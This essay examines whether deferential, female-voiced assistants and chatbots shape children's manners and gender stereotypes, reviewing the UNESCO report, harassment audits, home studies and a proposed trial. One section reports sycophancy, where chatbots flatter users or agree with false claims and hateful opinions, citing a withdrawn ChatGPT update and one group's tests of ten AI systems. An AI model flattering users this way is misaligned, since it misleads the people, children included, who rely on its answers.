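An assistant may have a female-sounding voice, a feminine name or persona, or deferential phrasing, and its users may give it bare commands. Critics of "servile" assistants often treat these four things as one, but any of them can occur without the others. Google launched its assistant with a female-sounding voice but no human name. A typed chatbot can apologise at length without having a voice. If a boy says "Alexa, stop" and the music stops, he has given a bare command to a machine with a woman's name but heard no deferential language.

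A child can align with a machine's voice or wording, but he probably learned to say "Alexa, stop" from his parents, who say it in front of him every day.

Names and personas may also mean less to a child than to an adult. Nextgov's *We Tested Bots Like Siri and Alexa* (2017) notes that "Siri" comes from an Old Norse name for a beautiful woman who leads you to victory, and that Microsoft named Cortana after a video-game character who appears as a naked hologram. Few six-year-olds know either fact, but many will recognise Alexa as a girl's name. In 2017 Amazon compared the assistant's personality to that of "a strong female colleague, family member, or friend".

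### UNESCO's argument

In May 2019 UNESCO published the best-known criticism of female assistants, *I'd Blush if I Could* (EQUALS Skills Coalition, 2019). The title was Siri's reply to a user who called it a bitch.

UNESCO argued that an assistant with a woman's voice teaches people what to expect of women. The assistant is always available, carries out orders whatever the user's tone, and responds to abuse with a joke or thanks. In a passage quoted by Digital Trends, UNESCO warned that this presents women as "docile and eager-to-please helpers". MIT Technology Review's *Female voice assistants fuel damaging gender stereotypes, says UN study* gives a milder example, in which Alexa answers "You're pretty" with "That's really nice, thanks!"

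The report also objected to the commands people give voice assistants. According to TechRadar's *Alexa, Siri, and Google Assistant promote sexist attitudes towards women, says UN*, the report drew on the scholar Safiya Noble, who argues that people, and children in particular, learn from orders such as "find x" or "call x" that women and girls exist to respond on demand.

In UN News' *Are robots sexist?*, Saniye Gülser Corat, then UNESCO's director for gender equality, said that the "hardwired subservience" of assistants affects the way users talk to a woman's voice, and also sets an example of how women react when someone asks them for something. Only the second effect could involve speech alignment, if girls adopted the assistants' apologetic phrases. The audits below tested only what assistants say, not how it affects listeners.

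UNESCO blamed the design on the small number of women in the industry, where they made up 12% of AI researchers and 6% of software developers. That may be part of the explanation, but Quartz, in an article republished by Nextgov, concluded that assistants had women's voices because customers liked them better. Deborah Harrison, a writer for Cortana, said in 2016 that her team did not want it to be subservient, but a year later Quartz still found its replies too passive.

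Neowin's *UN body raises concerns over digital assistants defaulting to female voices* reports that UNESCO recommends companies stop making assistants female by default, explore a machine voice that is neither male nor female, and program assistants to discourage gender-based insults.

### How assistants answered harassment

UNESCO's examples came after several attempts to test assistants systematically. In one of these, in 2017, the Quartz journalist Leah Fessler directed sexual remarks and insults at Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google's assistant, repeating them to see whether the answers changed. The assistants mostly evaded her remarks, sometimes answered graciously or flirtatiously, and rarely objected.

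In *#MeToo*, Cercas Curry and Rieser took their prompts from real customers. They estimated that about 4% of 360,000 conversations with a chatbot included sexually explicit remarks, condensed a sample of these remarks into 35 prompts, and tried them on the same four assistants and a range of other chatbots. The commercial assistants mostly gave no answer, offered search results or said they didn't understand. But Siri usually answered sexualised insults by telling the user off, which is hard to reconcile with its reputation for submissiveness a year later. The title of UNESCO's report quoted a real Siri reply, but Siri had others, including "There's no need for that".

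In a larger study, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019), in *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, collected 2,441 replies to abuse and had 472 people rate how acceptable they would be at work. On a scale from 0 to 1, polite refusals scored highest, at 0.48, and flirting and insulting the user back scored lowest, at 0.34. Yet Cortana refused politely only 17% of the time and Alexa only 2%. The ratings measure what adults find proper in an office, not which replies would stop the abuse or what parents would want a child to hear.

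Whether a reply counts as subservient is partly a matter of judgement. In the earlier study, two Western women of similar age sorted the replies into types. Their agreement was 0.66, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They had to decide, for instance, whether a joke brushed off a user's remark or invited another remark. "I'd blush if I could" could do either, depending on the listener and the tone of voice.

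These tests are also a poor guide to what children hear in ordinary use. Young children would never think of most of the prompts, although they may hear an older brother try them as a joke. They are likely to hear apologies often, because assistants often misunderstand children. Lines such as "My apologies, I don't understand" may come up far more for them than for their parents. This wording is mildly deferential, but people also apologise when they mishear someone, so a child who copied it would sound polite rather than servile.

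### New replies

Apple had already changed the reply quoted in the title of UNESCO's report by the time the report appeared. From April 2019, Siri answered the insult with "I don't know how to respond to that", which the EQUALS Skills Coalition considered just as submissive. In July 2020, researchers at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, tried some of Fessler's remarks on the assistants again. Brookings' *How AI bots and voice assistants reinforce gender bias* compares the answers with those Fessler received. In the table below, "insult" stands for "You're a bitch" and "compliment" for "You're pretty". Where an assistant had several answers, the table gives one.

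| Assistant | Insult, 2017 | Insult, 2020 | Compliment, 2017 | Compliment, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | "I'd blush if I could" | "I won't respond to that" | "How can you tell?" | "OK. Is there something I can help you with?" |
| Alexa | "Well, thanks for the feedback" | A dismissive noise | "That's really nice, thanks!" | "Thanks" |
| Cortana | "Well, that's not going to get us anywhere" | "Moving on" | A web search | "Beauty is in the photoreceptors of the beholder" |
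| Google Assistant | "My apologies, I don't understand" | "Please don't talk to me that way" | "Thank you, this plastic looks great, doesn't it?" | "Thanks" |

The answers to the insult changed most. "I won't respond" is a refusal, whereas "I don't know how to respond" presents the problem as the machine's shortcoming. Google's new reply is the only one in the table that tells the user to stop. The answers to the compliment changed less, and it is harder to say how to improve them, since most parents would be happy for a child to hear "thanks" after a compliment.

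The researchers tried only a handful of remarks, and the assistants' replies had been rewritten inconsistently. When called "a naughty girl", for example, Google's assistant looked up a Beyoncé song. But Apple dropped the reply "I'd blush if I could" in 2019, so it is no longer an example of what children hear.

The assistants also more consistently denied having a gender. When asked in 2017 whether it was a woman, Alexa answered, "I'm female in character". By 2020 it answered, "I'm not a woman, I'm an AI", in the same female-sounding voice.

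### New voices

Siri, Alexa, Cortana and Google Assistant all started with female-sounding default voices. By 2020, according to Brookings, the companies had taken different approaches. Google assigned new users a voice at random and named its voices after colours. Apple offered male and female voices in 34 of Siri's 41 language settings, but the female one was the default in about 27 of them, including American English. Microsoft had added a male voice for Cortana but had not made it the default. Alexa still had only a female voice for general use, plus celebrity voices, some of them male, for a few features.

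In 2021 Apple began asking people who set up Siri in English to choose a voice, and Amazon gave Alexa a male-sounding option. In 2022 Apple added an American voice that many listeners found hard to place as male or female. OpenAI launched ChatGPT's voice mode in 2023 with five voices.

In UTS's *Most AI assistants are feminine and it's fuelling dangerous stereotypes and abuse* (2026), the law professor Ramona Vijeyarasa writes that assistants "almost always default to female". That is too sweeping, because Google assigns voices at random and Apple asks users to choose one at set-up. She may still be right about what most households hear, since many people never change a setting and older devices stay in use for years. But she gives no count of current products, and her examples of gendered design are Siri's name and a medical system that IBM launched in 2015 with a male voice.

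Someone could identify the default voices fairly cheaply by buying each product, setting it up as a new customer in several languages, and recording the first voice it plays. The share of homes using each voice would be more useful for understanding what children hear, because a young child may hear only the voice a parent chose, however many the product offers.

The gender of talking toys may be harder to classify by voice alone. NPR's *'The Trojan Teddy Bear'* (2026) describes start-ups putting chatbots into dolls, action figures and robots. Most children will probably see a doll in a dress as a girl, whatever its voice, but they might see a stuffed bear with a high voice as any gender or none.

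### Does a female voice signal servitude?

Some people like female voices without associating them with servants. Clifford Nass, one of the researchers behind the "computers are social actors" idea, told CNN that it is much easier to find a female voice that everyone likes than a male one. Other supporters of female voices describe them as warm. On this view, companies choose women's voices because they are pleasant to listen to.

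Critics reply that the preference may itself come from a stereotype. Quartz quotes the journalist Jessi Hempel, who suggests that people hear female voices as helping them solve their own problems, and male voices as authorities who supply the answer. If so, a company could follow its customers' tastes and still reproduce old gender roles. IBM's choice of a male voice for a system that advised doctors fits this pattern, although one product is weak evidence.

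Assistants answer questions as well as take orders, and to a seven-year-old who asks how far away Saturn is, Alexa may sound like a woman who knows everything. If companies replaced every female voice with a male one, the child would hear that knowledge from a man instead. Children might therefore be better served by a mixture, such as male voices for setting kitchen timers and female voices for explaining the planets, than by a ban on one kind. Vijeyarasa herself accepts that assistants with a feminine persona can do good, and cites chatbots in Kenya that helped young people get information about sexual health.

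Users also differ in whether they treat an assistant as a woman. In *Alexa, Google, Siri*, Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2021) compared companies' claims that their assistants are neither gendered nor human-like with the pronouns people use for them. They found that the assistants' output was ambiguous about whether they were human, and that users tended to personify and gender them as a result. So a company cannot remove gender just by having the assistant deny it. But pronouns are an imperfect guide to what people believe. Sailors call ships "she", and a child who calls Alexa "she" may be repeating what her parents say.

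### Voices that sound neither male nor female

A company that wants to avoid both female and male voices could try one that listeners can't classify. In 2019 a group that included Copenhagen Pride released Q, a voice pitched between the ranges typical of men and women. But vowel formants also differ between men and women on average, so a voice with a medium pitch may still sound like a high-voiced man or a low-voiced woman.

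A voice isn't necessarily neutral just because listeners split evenly over whether it belongs to a man or a woman. If 100 people must choose and 50 pick each answer, they may all have been unsure and guessed, or half may have clearly heard a man and the other half a woman. Researchers can tell these results apart by adding a "neither" option and asking how certain each listener is. They would need to test children separately, because young boys and girls have similar voices and may rely on different cues than adults do.

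A gender-neutral agent might also attract less abuse. UTS cites a 2023 experiment in which 18% of interactions with a female-looking agent focused on sex, compared with 10% for a male-looking one and 2% for a robot with no gender. But a robot differs from a human-looking figure in more than gender, and people may have fewer sexual thoughts about any robot. Comparing the female and male figures is fairer, and that difference is smaller. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the voice.

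### From apology to flattery

Language models have a different weakness called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and praise them even when the users are wrong. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer an answer that agrees with them. Cercas Curry and Rieser warned in 2018 that judging systems by customer satisfaction could produce an echo chamber if the systems learned to agree with users regardless of what was true or right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its ChatGPT models because the update had made the model too flattering.

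Sycophantic replies, like the older servile ones, avoid displeasing the user. If a boy is rude, an assistant might thank him for his feedback, and a chatbot might tell him he has every right to be annoyed. Neither objects to his rudeness, as his sister would.

But chatbot flattery works differently from the older assistants' scripted replies. A writer composed "I'd blush if I could" in advance, and Apple could delete it. No one writes a chatbot's flattery line by line, so a developer has to change how the model behaves in general. The old replies also demeaned the assistant, whereas flattery praises the user and affects the content of an answer as well as its tone. If a girl says that whales are fish, an older assistant will probably read out a definition or fail to understand her, while a sycophantic chatbot might call it a clever observation and carry on as if it were true. Flattery also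 doesn't depend on gender, since a chatbot can flatter just as easily in a deep voice or in text.

An experiment by Cercas Curry and Rieser hints at how an agreeable model can end up flirting. They trained a simple language model on conversations with the profanity removed, expecting it to behave better, but 44% of its replies to their sexual prompts could pass for flirting. When told that a user loved watching porn, it answered "Please tell me more about that!" The same reply would be harmless after a remark about football, but here it became flirtatious because the model showed the same interest in whatever the user brought up. Current models are far more capable and better at spotting such remarks, but the experiment explains why filtering bad words out of the training data is not enough to prevent these replies.

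In 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism, tested whether ten AI systems would agree with hateful opinions, using 180 conversations about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) reports that about one in thirty replies from mainstream systems counted as high-risk. Companion apps did worse than general assistants, and harmful replies became more likely as conversations went on. The testers raised these subjects deliberately, and they were not children, so the rate in everyday use is probably much lower.

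Auditing a conversational agent with a list of single prompts no longer works well. The systems in Cercas Curry and Rieser's larger study gave an average of 1.3 different answers to a prompt, however often it was repeated, so a list of prompts and answers described them fairly completely. But a chatbot can give a different answer each time and become more agreeable after half an hour of conversation, which such a list would miss.

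Some children appear to use chatbots in ways that would expose them to a lot of agreement. In the American survey of children aged 9 to 17, 40% of those who used AI had practised conversations or social skills with it, and 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems. A quarter of those who had discussed feelings or problems said they sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do. We can't tell from the survey whether the AI responded to them patiently or just took their side in every quarrel.

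Younger children are more likely to hear such wording from a toy. Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) describes toys that remember past conversations and simulate emotional responses. After testing three of them, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, the organisation rated the risk of AI toys as "unacceptable" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). It advises parents not to give one to a child aged 5 or under. Its main concerns were child development, privacy, safety and emotional attachment, not gender.

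A toy could also use gendered language about the child. The audits of assistants did not check for this because they tested only how the machine spoke about itself. A doll might tell a girl she is pretty and a boy he is strong without sounding subservient. Testers could hold the same long conversations with a toy twice, once as a girl called Emily and once as a boy called Jack, and count what it praises each child for. They could also say something false or rude as each child and note whether the toy objects.

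## Does this language affect children's manners or ideas about gender?

Parents worry that children who order Alexa around will become rude, or will grow up thinking that women are there to serve. There is little evidence for either effect. A few parents have noticed a change in how their children speak to people, and researchers have found that adults apply gender stereotypes to synthetic voices, but neither finding shows that assistants make children ruder or more sexist.

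### Copying, commanding and associating

UNESCO's argument about female assistants combined three hypotheses, each of which needs different evidence.

A girl who hears Alexa apologise every day might start to apologise more herself. This copying hypothesis is the only one of the three that involves speech alignment, because the child becomes more like the machine only in this one. To support it, researchers would have to show that she apologises to people more than she used to, and more than children whose assistant rarely says sorry.

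A boy who gets his music by saying "Alexa, play the dinosaur song" might start saying "Mum, get my shoes". On the hypothesis that commanding a machine becomes a habit, he would be talking to people the way he talks to Alexa, rather than copying Alexa, which doesn't give him orders. He might become curter with everyone, or only with women because the machine sounds like one. To show that the habit affects women more, researchers would have to count boys' commands to men and women separately, and compare boys whose assistant sounds female with boys whose assistant sounds male.

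The association hypothesis is about beliefs. A child who keeps hearing a device with a woman's voice obey orders might come to expect women to serve, even if the child's own speech doesn't change. Recordings of that speech might not show this expectation, so researchers would have to test what the child expects of men and women.

A child who picked up Alexa's wording would sound more polite, while one who spoke to people in the commands he uses with Alexa would sound less polite. If both happened, a study that gave each child a single politeness score might find no change.

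### What happens at home

Children hear adults give machines many commands without saying "please." Scholastic News' *Should We Be Polite to Alexa?* cites a 2019 Pew study in which only 19% of people with smart speakers regularly said it to the devices.

Garg and Sengupta (2020), in *He Is Just Like Me*, examined how 18 American families talked to their Google Home speakers. They collected the speakers' voice logs, which covered 58 weeks per family on average, and interviewed parents and children separately. Children aged 5 to 7 were often affectionate, telling the speaker they loved it and asking how it was doing and when it was born. Older children mostly regarded it as a machine and often called it stupid or dumb when it failed to answer.

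The University of Washington's *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026) describes similar insults from eight children who tried AI toys. The children first asked the toys' names. After the toys had trouble communicating, the children called them "ugly" and "evil" and joked about throwing them in the ocean.

These observations complicate the commanding hypothesis. The youngest children in the families Garg and Sengupta studied were the kindest to the speaker, yet they should be most at risk if children carry habits over to people because they confuse machines with people. The older children may have felt free to insult the speaker because they knew it wasn't a person. A habit could still spread without that confusion, much as someone who swears at his car may swear more at home.

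Some parents did report that their children spoke to people the way they spoke to the speaker. In four of the families, children often spoke loudly so that the speaker would understand them. Parents in two of these families, one with a boy of 5 and the other with a girl of 14, said the child had come to use an aggressive tone with friends and relatives. The boy's mother said he shouted when she wasn't listening: "He thinks, as Google responds to such a tone, I would too."

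The logs make these reports a little more convincing. After the first 14 weeks, children in these four families were still repeating themselves, raising their voices or otherwise adjusting their speech in about 80% of their commands, so the complaints came from homes where children had often practised speaking this way. But five-year-olds also shouted at inattentive mothers before smart speakers existed, and the logs didn't include conversations between people. Without earlier recordings, we can't tell whether the boy shouted more because of the speaker. If he did, he was carrying over the way he spoke to the device, not imitating the assistant's voice.

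Some of the public worry rests on predictions. Despite its headline, Computer Weekly's *Alexa makes children rude* reports a forecast by the research firm Childwise, which sees a real risk that children will speak to people the way they order Alexa about.

### A reassuring result for adults

Burton and Gaskin (2019), in *Thank You, Siri*, surveyed and observed 274 people to measure how polite they were in general and to digital assistants. According to their university's announcement, *Are Siri and Alexa making us ruder?* (BYU, 2019), the researchers found little reason to worry about adults, although they had expected people's treatment of assistants to affect how they treated each other.

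It is hard to detect influence by comparing how politely people treat Siri with how politely they treat their colleagues. If the two had been linked, the reason might have been that some people are curt with everyone. The lack of a link is more informative, because a strong carry-over from Siri to colleagues should have produced one. However, a sample of 274 people is too small to rule out a weak effect.

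The participants were young adults, whose habits were already largely formed. Burton and Gaskin think the way adults treat assistants doesn't matter because adults don't see them as human enough. They expect a different result with children, and stronger effects from robots with expressive eyes and moving parts. They may be right, but they didn't test either prediction.

### Saying "please" to a machine

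In 2018 Google and Amazon responded to parents' worries by adding features that reward politeness. In Lifehacker's example of Google's feature, Pretty Please, a child says, "Hey Google, please set a timer for 10 minutes", and the assistant answers, "Thanks for asking so nicely!" and starts the timer. Amazon's Magic Word similarly acknowledges a "please" or "thank you". Lifehacker says Google's feature is optional and doesn't scold anyone for being curt, but University of Michigan's *Will Alexa ruin your kids?* (2018) says it reminds children to "say the magic word" before it responds. The difference matters because a child who gets her timer with or without saying "please" can easily drop the word once the praise becomes boring.

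The "bungo" experiment gives some reason to think such a feature could work. After a machine taught children a word and rewarded them for using it, most used it with a parent, though few used it with a stranger. But "please" is not a new word that a child can turn into a private joke, and her parents probably already tell her to say it. People also rarely praise each other for saying it, so a habit that depends on praise may fade.

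To test the feature properly, researchers could turn it on for a randomly chosen half of the families in a study and count how often children in both groups say "please" at dinner. They should count again after turning it off. Counting only what children say to the smart speaker would show whether they like being thanked, but not whether their manners with other people had improved.

Garg and Sengupta also point out that a child can say "please" angrily or sarcastically and Pretty Please will still reward the word. They suggest that a speaker could also reward children for being polite to their families. But it would have to listen to family conversations, and parents in six of the 18 families they studied already muted the speaker or switched it off when they weren't using it.

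Others oppose teaching children to be polite to a device. A parent quoted in Nautilus' *Don't Worry If Your Kids Aren't Polite to Alexa* did not want children to think they had to say "please" to "a surveillance system". The University of Michigan article reports that many psychologists are less concerned than parents about politeness to assistants, and that the issue may even be a red herring. A child who says "please" to her grandmother acknowledges that she is asking for a favour and that her grandmother could refuse. An assistant asked to set a timer has no such choice, so a child might learn to treat "please" as just a word that makes a request work.

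The best argument for being polite to machines is the example it sets for children, which matters whether or not machines deserve politeness. In the South China Morning Post's *Please Alexa, thank you Siri*, the neuropsychologist Laura Phillips recommends using manners around very young children who don't know that the assistant is a machine, because we want them to hear people being kind to each other. Her advice is compatible with letting a nine-year-old who knows that Alexa is a machine say "Alexa, stop".

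### Do children hear a woman?

Children probably have to think of an assistant as female, at least at some level, before they connect its service with women. Children often give everyday objects a gender, according to *A comparative study of gendered object reasoning in children*, which compared how 21 multilingual pre-adolescents and two language models classified ten familiar things. A child who calls a speaker "she" may therefore be giving it a gender as she would a silent object, such as a teapot. Researchers could find out how much the voice matters by also asking children about silent objects.

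Children don't always judge a speaker's gender by its voice either. In Garg and Sengupta's paper, a five-year-old boy said of his family's speaker, "I know he likes blue more than red, just like me." Google's assistant had launched with a female-sounding voice, so he may have been calling a woman's voice "he". A six-year-old girl named her speaker Ella after a friend who had died, dressed it in a silk scarf and called it "she". These are only two children, but both seem to have imagined a companion like themselves rather than a female servant.

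Adults apply gender stereotypes to machines, at least in some tasks. In a 1997 experiment by Clifford Nass and colleagues, people rated a computer tutor as more competent when its voice matched the gender stereotype for the topic, male for technology and female for love and relationships. In a 2014 experiment by Dieta Kuchenbrandt and colleagues, people sorted a sewing kit or a toolbox by following a robot's instructions. But they did worse with the sewing kit whether the robot was presented as male or female, and matching the robot's gender to the task didn't help.

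In *Social associations between voices and semantics affect word learning in voice-AI contexts*, Zellou, Rácz and Barreda (2026) tested whether stereotypes affect what adults learn from a synthetic voice. They had 231 students, aged about 20 on average, use a mock language-learning app called WordBot. The app used one female and one male voice to teach 16 invented words, such as "fanet" for lipstick and "iguf" for hammer. For about half of the students, the female voice taught the words for things that other people had rated as feminine, including a handbag and perfume, and the male voice taught the words for things rated as masculine, including a football and a steak. For the rest, the voices were swapped. Afterwards, the students heard each word and tried to pick its picture from all 16.

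Students learned less when voice and meaning didn't match. Based on the published coefficients, a typical student who heard the ordinary voices would pick the right picture about 54% of the time when they matched and about 39% when they didn't. Guessing can't explain most of this gap. A student who has forgotten a word but expects a woman to talk about handbags can guess from eight pictures instead of 16. This raises the chance of guessing right from about 6% to about 12%, which would add only about four points to the overall score.

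The researchers also altered the pitch and resonance of some voices so that listeners usually heard the men as women and the women as men. The mismatch seemed to matter less with these voices, but the margin of error was wide enough that there may have been no difference.

This is good evidence that stereotypes can affect how adults learn from a machine. The association hypothesis is about the opposite effect, that a child's experience with the machine changes what she expects of women. The experiment also did not involve service, since lipstick and hammers have little to do with who gives orders. If children remember best what fits their existing stereotypes, a similar process could make those stereotypes harder to change, but Zellou and colleagues tested only adults. They also repeat UNESCO's warning about female assistants, which their experiment was not designed to test.

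To show that an assistant changes children's stereotypes, researchers would need to measure those stereotypes before and after the children used it, and compare assistants with different voices. A child who links women with service after a year with Alexa may have learned that association from picture books, or from seeing who does the housework.

### An adviser as well as a servant

Children may listen more closely to a machine they respect. Two studies suggest that children think machines have minds. Duke University's *Roomba your pet and Alexa your friend* reports that children say Alexa can think, choose to speak and have emotions. *Theory of AI Mind* describes an experiment on whether people understand that two devices can share the same beliefs, as two copies of an assistant might if they draw on the same data. Adults understood this, but children aged 3 to 8 treated two devices just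 like two people.

Children also like to ask machines for facts. The Joan Ganz Cooney Center's *Children's Trust in Technology* (2026), by Lauren Girouard and Susan Gelman, reports that by the age of 7 children say they would rather get facts from a smart device than from a teacher, parent or friend. In *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, more children chose to put a science question to a voice assistant than to a teacher, before hearing either explain anything. In *Children prefer to learn from smart devices*, Wojcik, Prasad and colleagues (2021) found that 30 children aged 5 and 6 would rather learn about obscure animals from an Amazon Echo than from a person, but didn't trust the Echo more.

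Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and colleagues at Uppsala University in Sweden studied whether children would choose a chatbot or their own parent to answer questions. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes the study, which appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior Reports* in September 2026. The researchers tested 35 six-year-olds and 35 eight-year-olds. Each child had a phone connected to a parent in a nearby room and an iPad running ChatGPT's voice mode, and chose whether the parent or ChatGPT should answer each of 21 questions. Seven questions were factual, such as how far away the moon is. Seven were personal, such as what the child's first word had been. The other seven were about reading people, such as what it means if someone looks at you a lot without saying anything.

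The table shows how many of the seven questions of each type children asked ChatGPT on average, calculated from the scores in SmarterArticles. Children with no preference would have averaged 3.5.

| Type of question | Six-year-olds | Eight-year-olds |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Reading other people | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| The child's own life | 2.2 | 1.4 |

Children preferred ChatGPT for questions about other people as well as for facts, though 82% said that the AI could make mistakes. One child explained, "The AI knows more about everything, but my mom knows more about me."

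The result for questions about people differs from earlier work. Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *3- to 6-Year-Old Children's Epistemic Trust in Intelligent Voice Assistants*, found that young children were more inclined to ask a voice assistant about nature than about social matters. The results might differ because their participants were younger, or because earlier voice assistants were much worse at discussing social matters such as a puzzling look from a classmate.

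The Uppsala children may also have been curious about a new gadget. They had chatted with ChatGPT for about five minutes beforehand, but could ask their parents questions any day. All of them came from one university city, and the researchers didn't ask them to explain their choices.

These children treated the machine as an adviser, which doesn't fit well with seeing it as a servant, though a child could see it as both, as she might see a librarian. If children choose the machine to explain other people's behaviour, its wording is more likely to influence how they talk about feelings and motives. Astor and colleagues raise this possibility, but they measured whom children asked, not whether the answers changed how children spoke, behaved or thought about women.

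### The case for precaution, and the case against

The strongest argument for acting now is that the children most exposed to any influence are still learning what to expect of people. *Honest machines?*, a review of research on technology and trust, concludes that young children are highly susceptible to features that make a machine seem human. Children also notice gendered patterns in speech early. Zellou and colleagues cite research in which carers used more standard pronunciations with girls than with boys, and other research in which very young children already spoke in gendered ways. A machine that always obeys in a woman's voice would add to what children learn about gender.

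In five of the families Garg and Sengupta studied, parents also used a "repeat after me" command to give instructions in the speaker's voice, because their children were more willing to follow them that way. One father said his child gladly tidied his room when he believed his best friend was asking.

Such an effect could be small for each child and still matter across millions of children. It might also not appear until the children have grown up. If companies can avoid the risk cheaply, they have little reason to wait for proof.

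Sceptics can point out that children learn early to suit their speech to the listener. Hiniker and colleagues cite research showing that children also make requests more or less directly depending on the listener's status. A boy who gives Alexa orders but asks his teacher nicely is doing what competent speakers do. His mother, aunts and female teachers also tell him what to do, which gives him evidence against the idea that women exist to obey.

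Children's limited exposure also supports the sceptics, at least for older assistants. The families in Garg and Sengupta's study gave the speaker an average of 37 commands in weeks when they used it. Children gave about 31% of all commands, or roughly 11 a week for all the children in a household. A child almost certainly hears far more speech from people during a single breakfast. Families also went an average of 15 weeks without using the speaker.

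This argument is weaker for chatbots and talking toys, which can keep a child talking for an hour. Human speech is also full of stereotypes, so hearing a lot of it doesn't necessarily protect a child from a machine's stereotypes, which may be the same ones.

The sceptics currently have the better case on manners, because children adapt their speech to the listener from an early age and the evidence of carry-over comes from a couple of parents. There is little evidence either way on gender. Studies should focus on children who perceive the agent as a woman and hear it often.

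### A study that could decide

Researchers could recruit children aged 4 to 7 from families that don't yet own a talking device, and randomly give most of them an agent for a year. The agent would come in four versions, with a male or female voice and an apologetic or plain-spoken style. When it misunderstood a child, an apologetic agent might say "I'm so sorry, that's my fault", and a plain-spoken one "I didn't catch that". The remaining families would get their agent at the end of the year.

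| Hypothesis | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Apologetic agent or plain-spoken one | Children apologise and defer to people more after living with the apologetic agent |
| Commanding people in general | Agent or no agent | Children with an agent give people more bare commands |
| Commanding women | Female voice or male voice | Children with the female voice give women, but not men, more bare commands |
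| Association | Female voice or male voice | Children with the female voice connect women with service more strongly |

The researchers would record each child's speech with family and at preschool on several ordinary days, before the agent arrived and every few months afterwards. The people counting apologies and commands would not know which agent the child had. The researchers could also stage a situation in which the child needs help from an unfamiliar man or woman, since children may speak differently to strangers.

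Children's beliefs about gender need a separate test, preferably one in which they can't easily guess the right answer. Zellou and colleagues describe a task that Most, Sorber and Cunningham published in 2007, in which people hear a voice say a word and decide whether the speaker is a man or a woman. They are slower when the word doesn't fit the stereotype, as when a woman says "football". Researchers could use words like "help" and "boss" to see whether children with a female agent became quicker to recognise a woman's voice when it said "help".

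For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, the study would need about 800 children with an agent and about 270 more without one. Each child with an agent would count towards both the comparison of voices and the comparison of wording. Both sides should agree beforehand on what size of effect would be too small to matter. Otherwise, a sceptic could dismiss any positive result as trivial, and a worried parent could dismiss any negative one because the study was too short.

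Researchers could instead follow families who buy a device themselves, starting before they buy it. This would cost less and show how families use the device in real life, but without random assignment, the researchers could not be sure what caused any change.

### What companies and parents could do now

Companies could vary the voices that children hear, as Google has done by assigning them at random. Zellou and colleagues suggest that hearing a wider range of voices may make fewer of them seem odd. But people in their experiment learned better from voices that matched gender stereotypes, so a company that chose voices only to raise test scores could have a woman teach the word for "perfume" and a man teach the word for "drill".

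Wording is easy to change too. An agent can say without grovelling that it didn't understand, and can say "please" when it asks a child to repeat something. The child then hears courteous language without having to be courteous to an object. To discourage shouting, the agent could tell the child that it can hear a normal voice, if that is true.

Hanulíková and colleagues recommend considering voices that are expressive but openly artificial, in part because children comply more with robots that sound human. An openly artificial voice might also make the agent seem less like a woman, though a company would have to test that with children. *Honest machines?* suggests that different ages need different precautions, because younger children are more likely to see a machine as a person, while older children and adults are more likely to trust its information too much.

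Parents can say "please" in front of a toddler and talk with an older child about why the machine speaks as it does. Schools could do the same. ADM+S's *Enhancing primary years AI literacy and ethics* describes an Australian pilot in which children aged 6 to 9 talked to a voice chatbot designed to "always agree" and compared it with others that behaved differently. Comparing chatbots this way can show children that people chose how each one talks.
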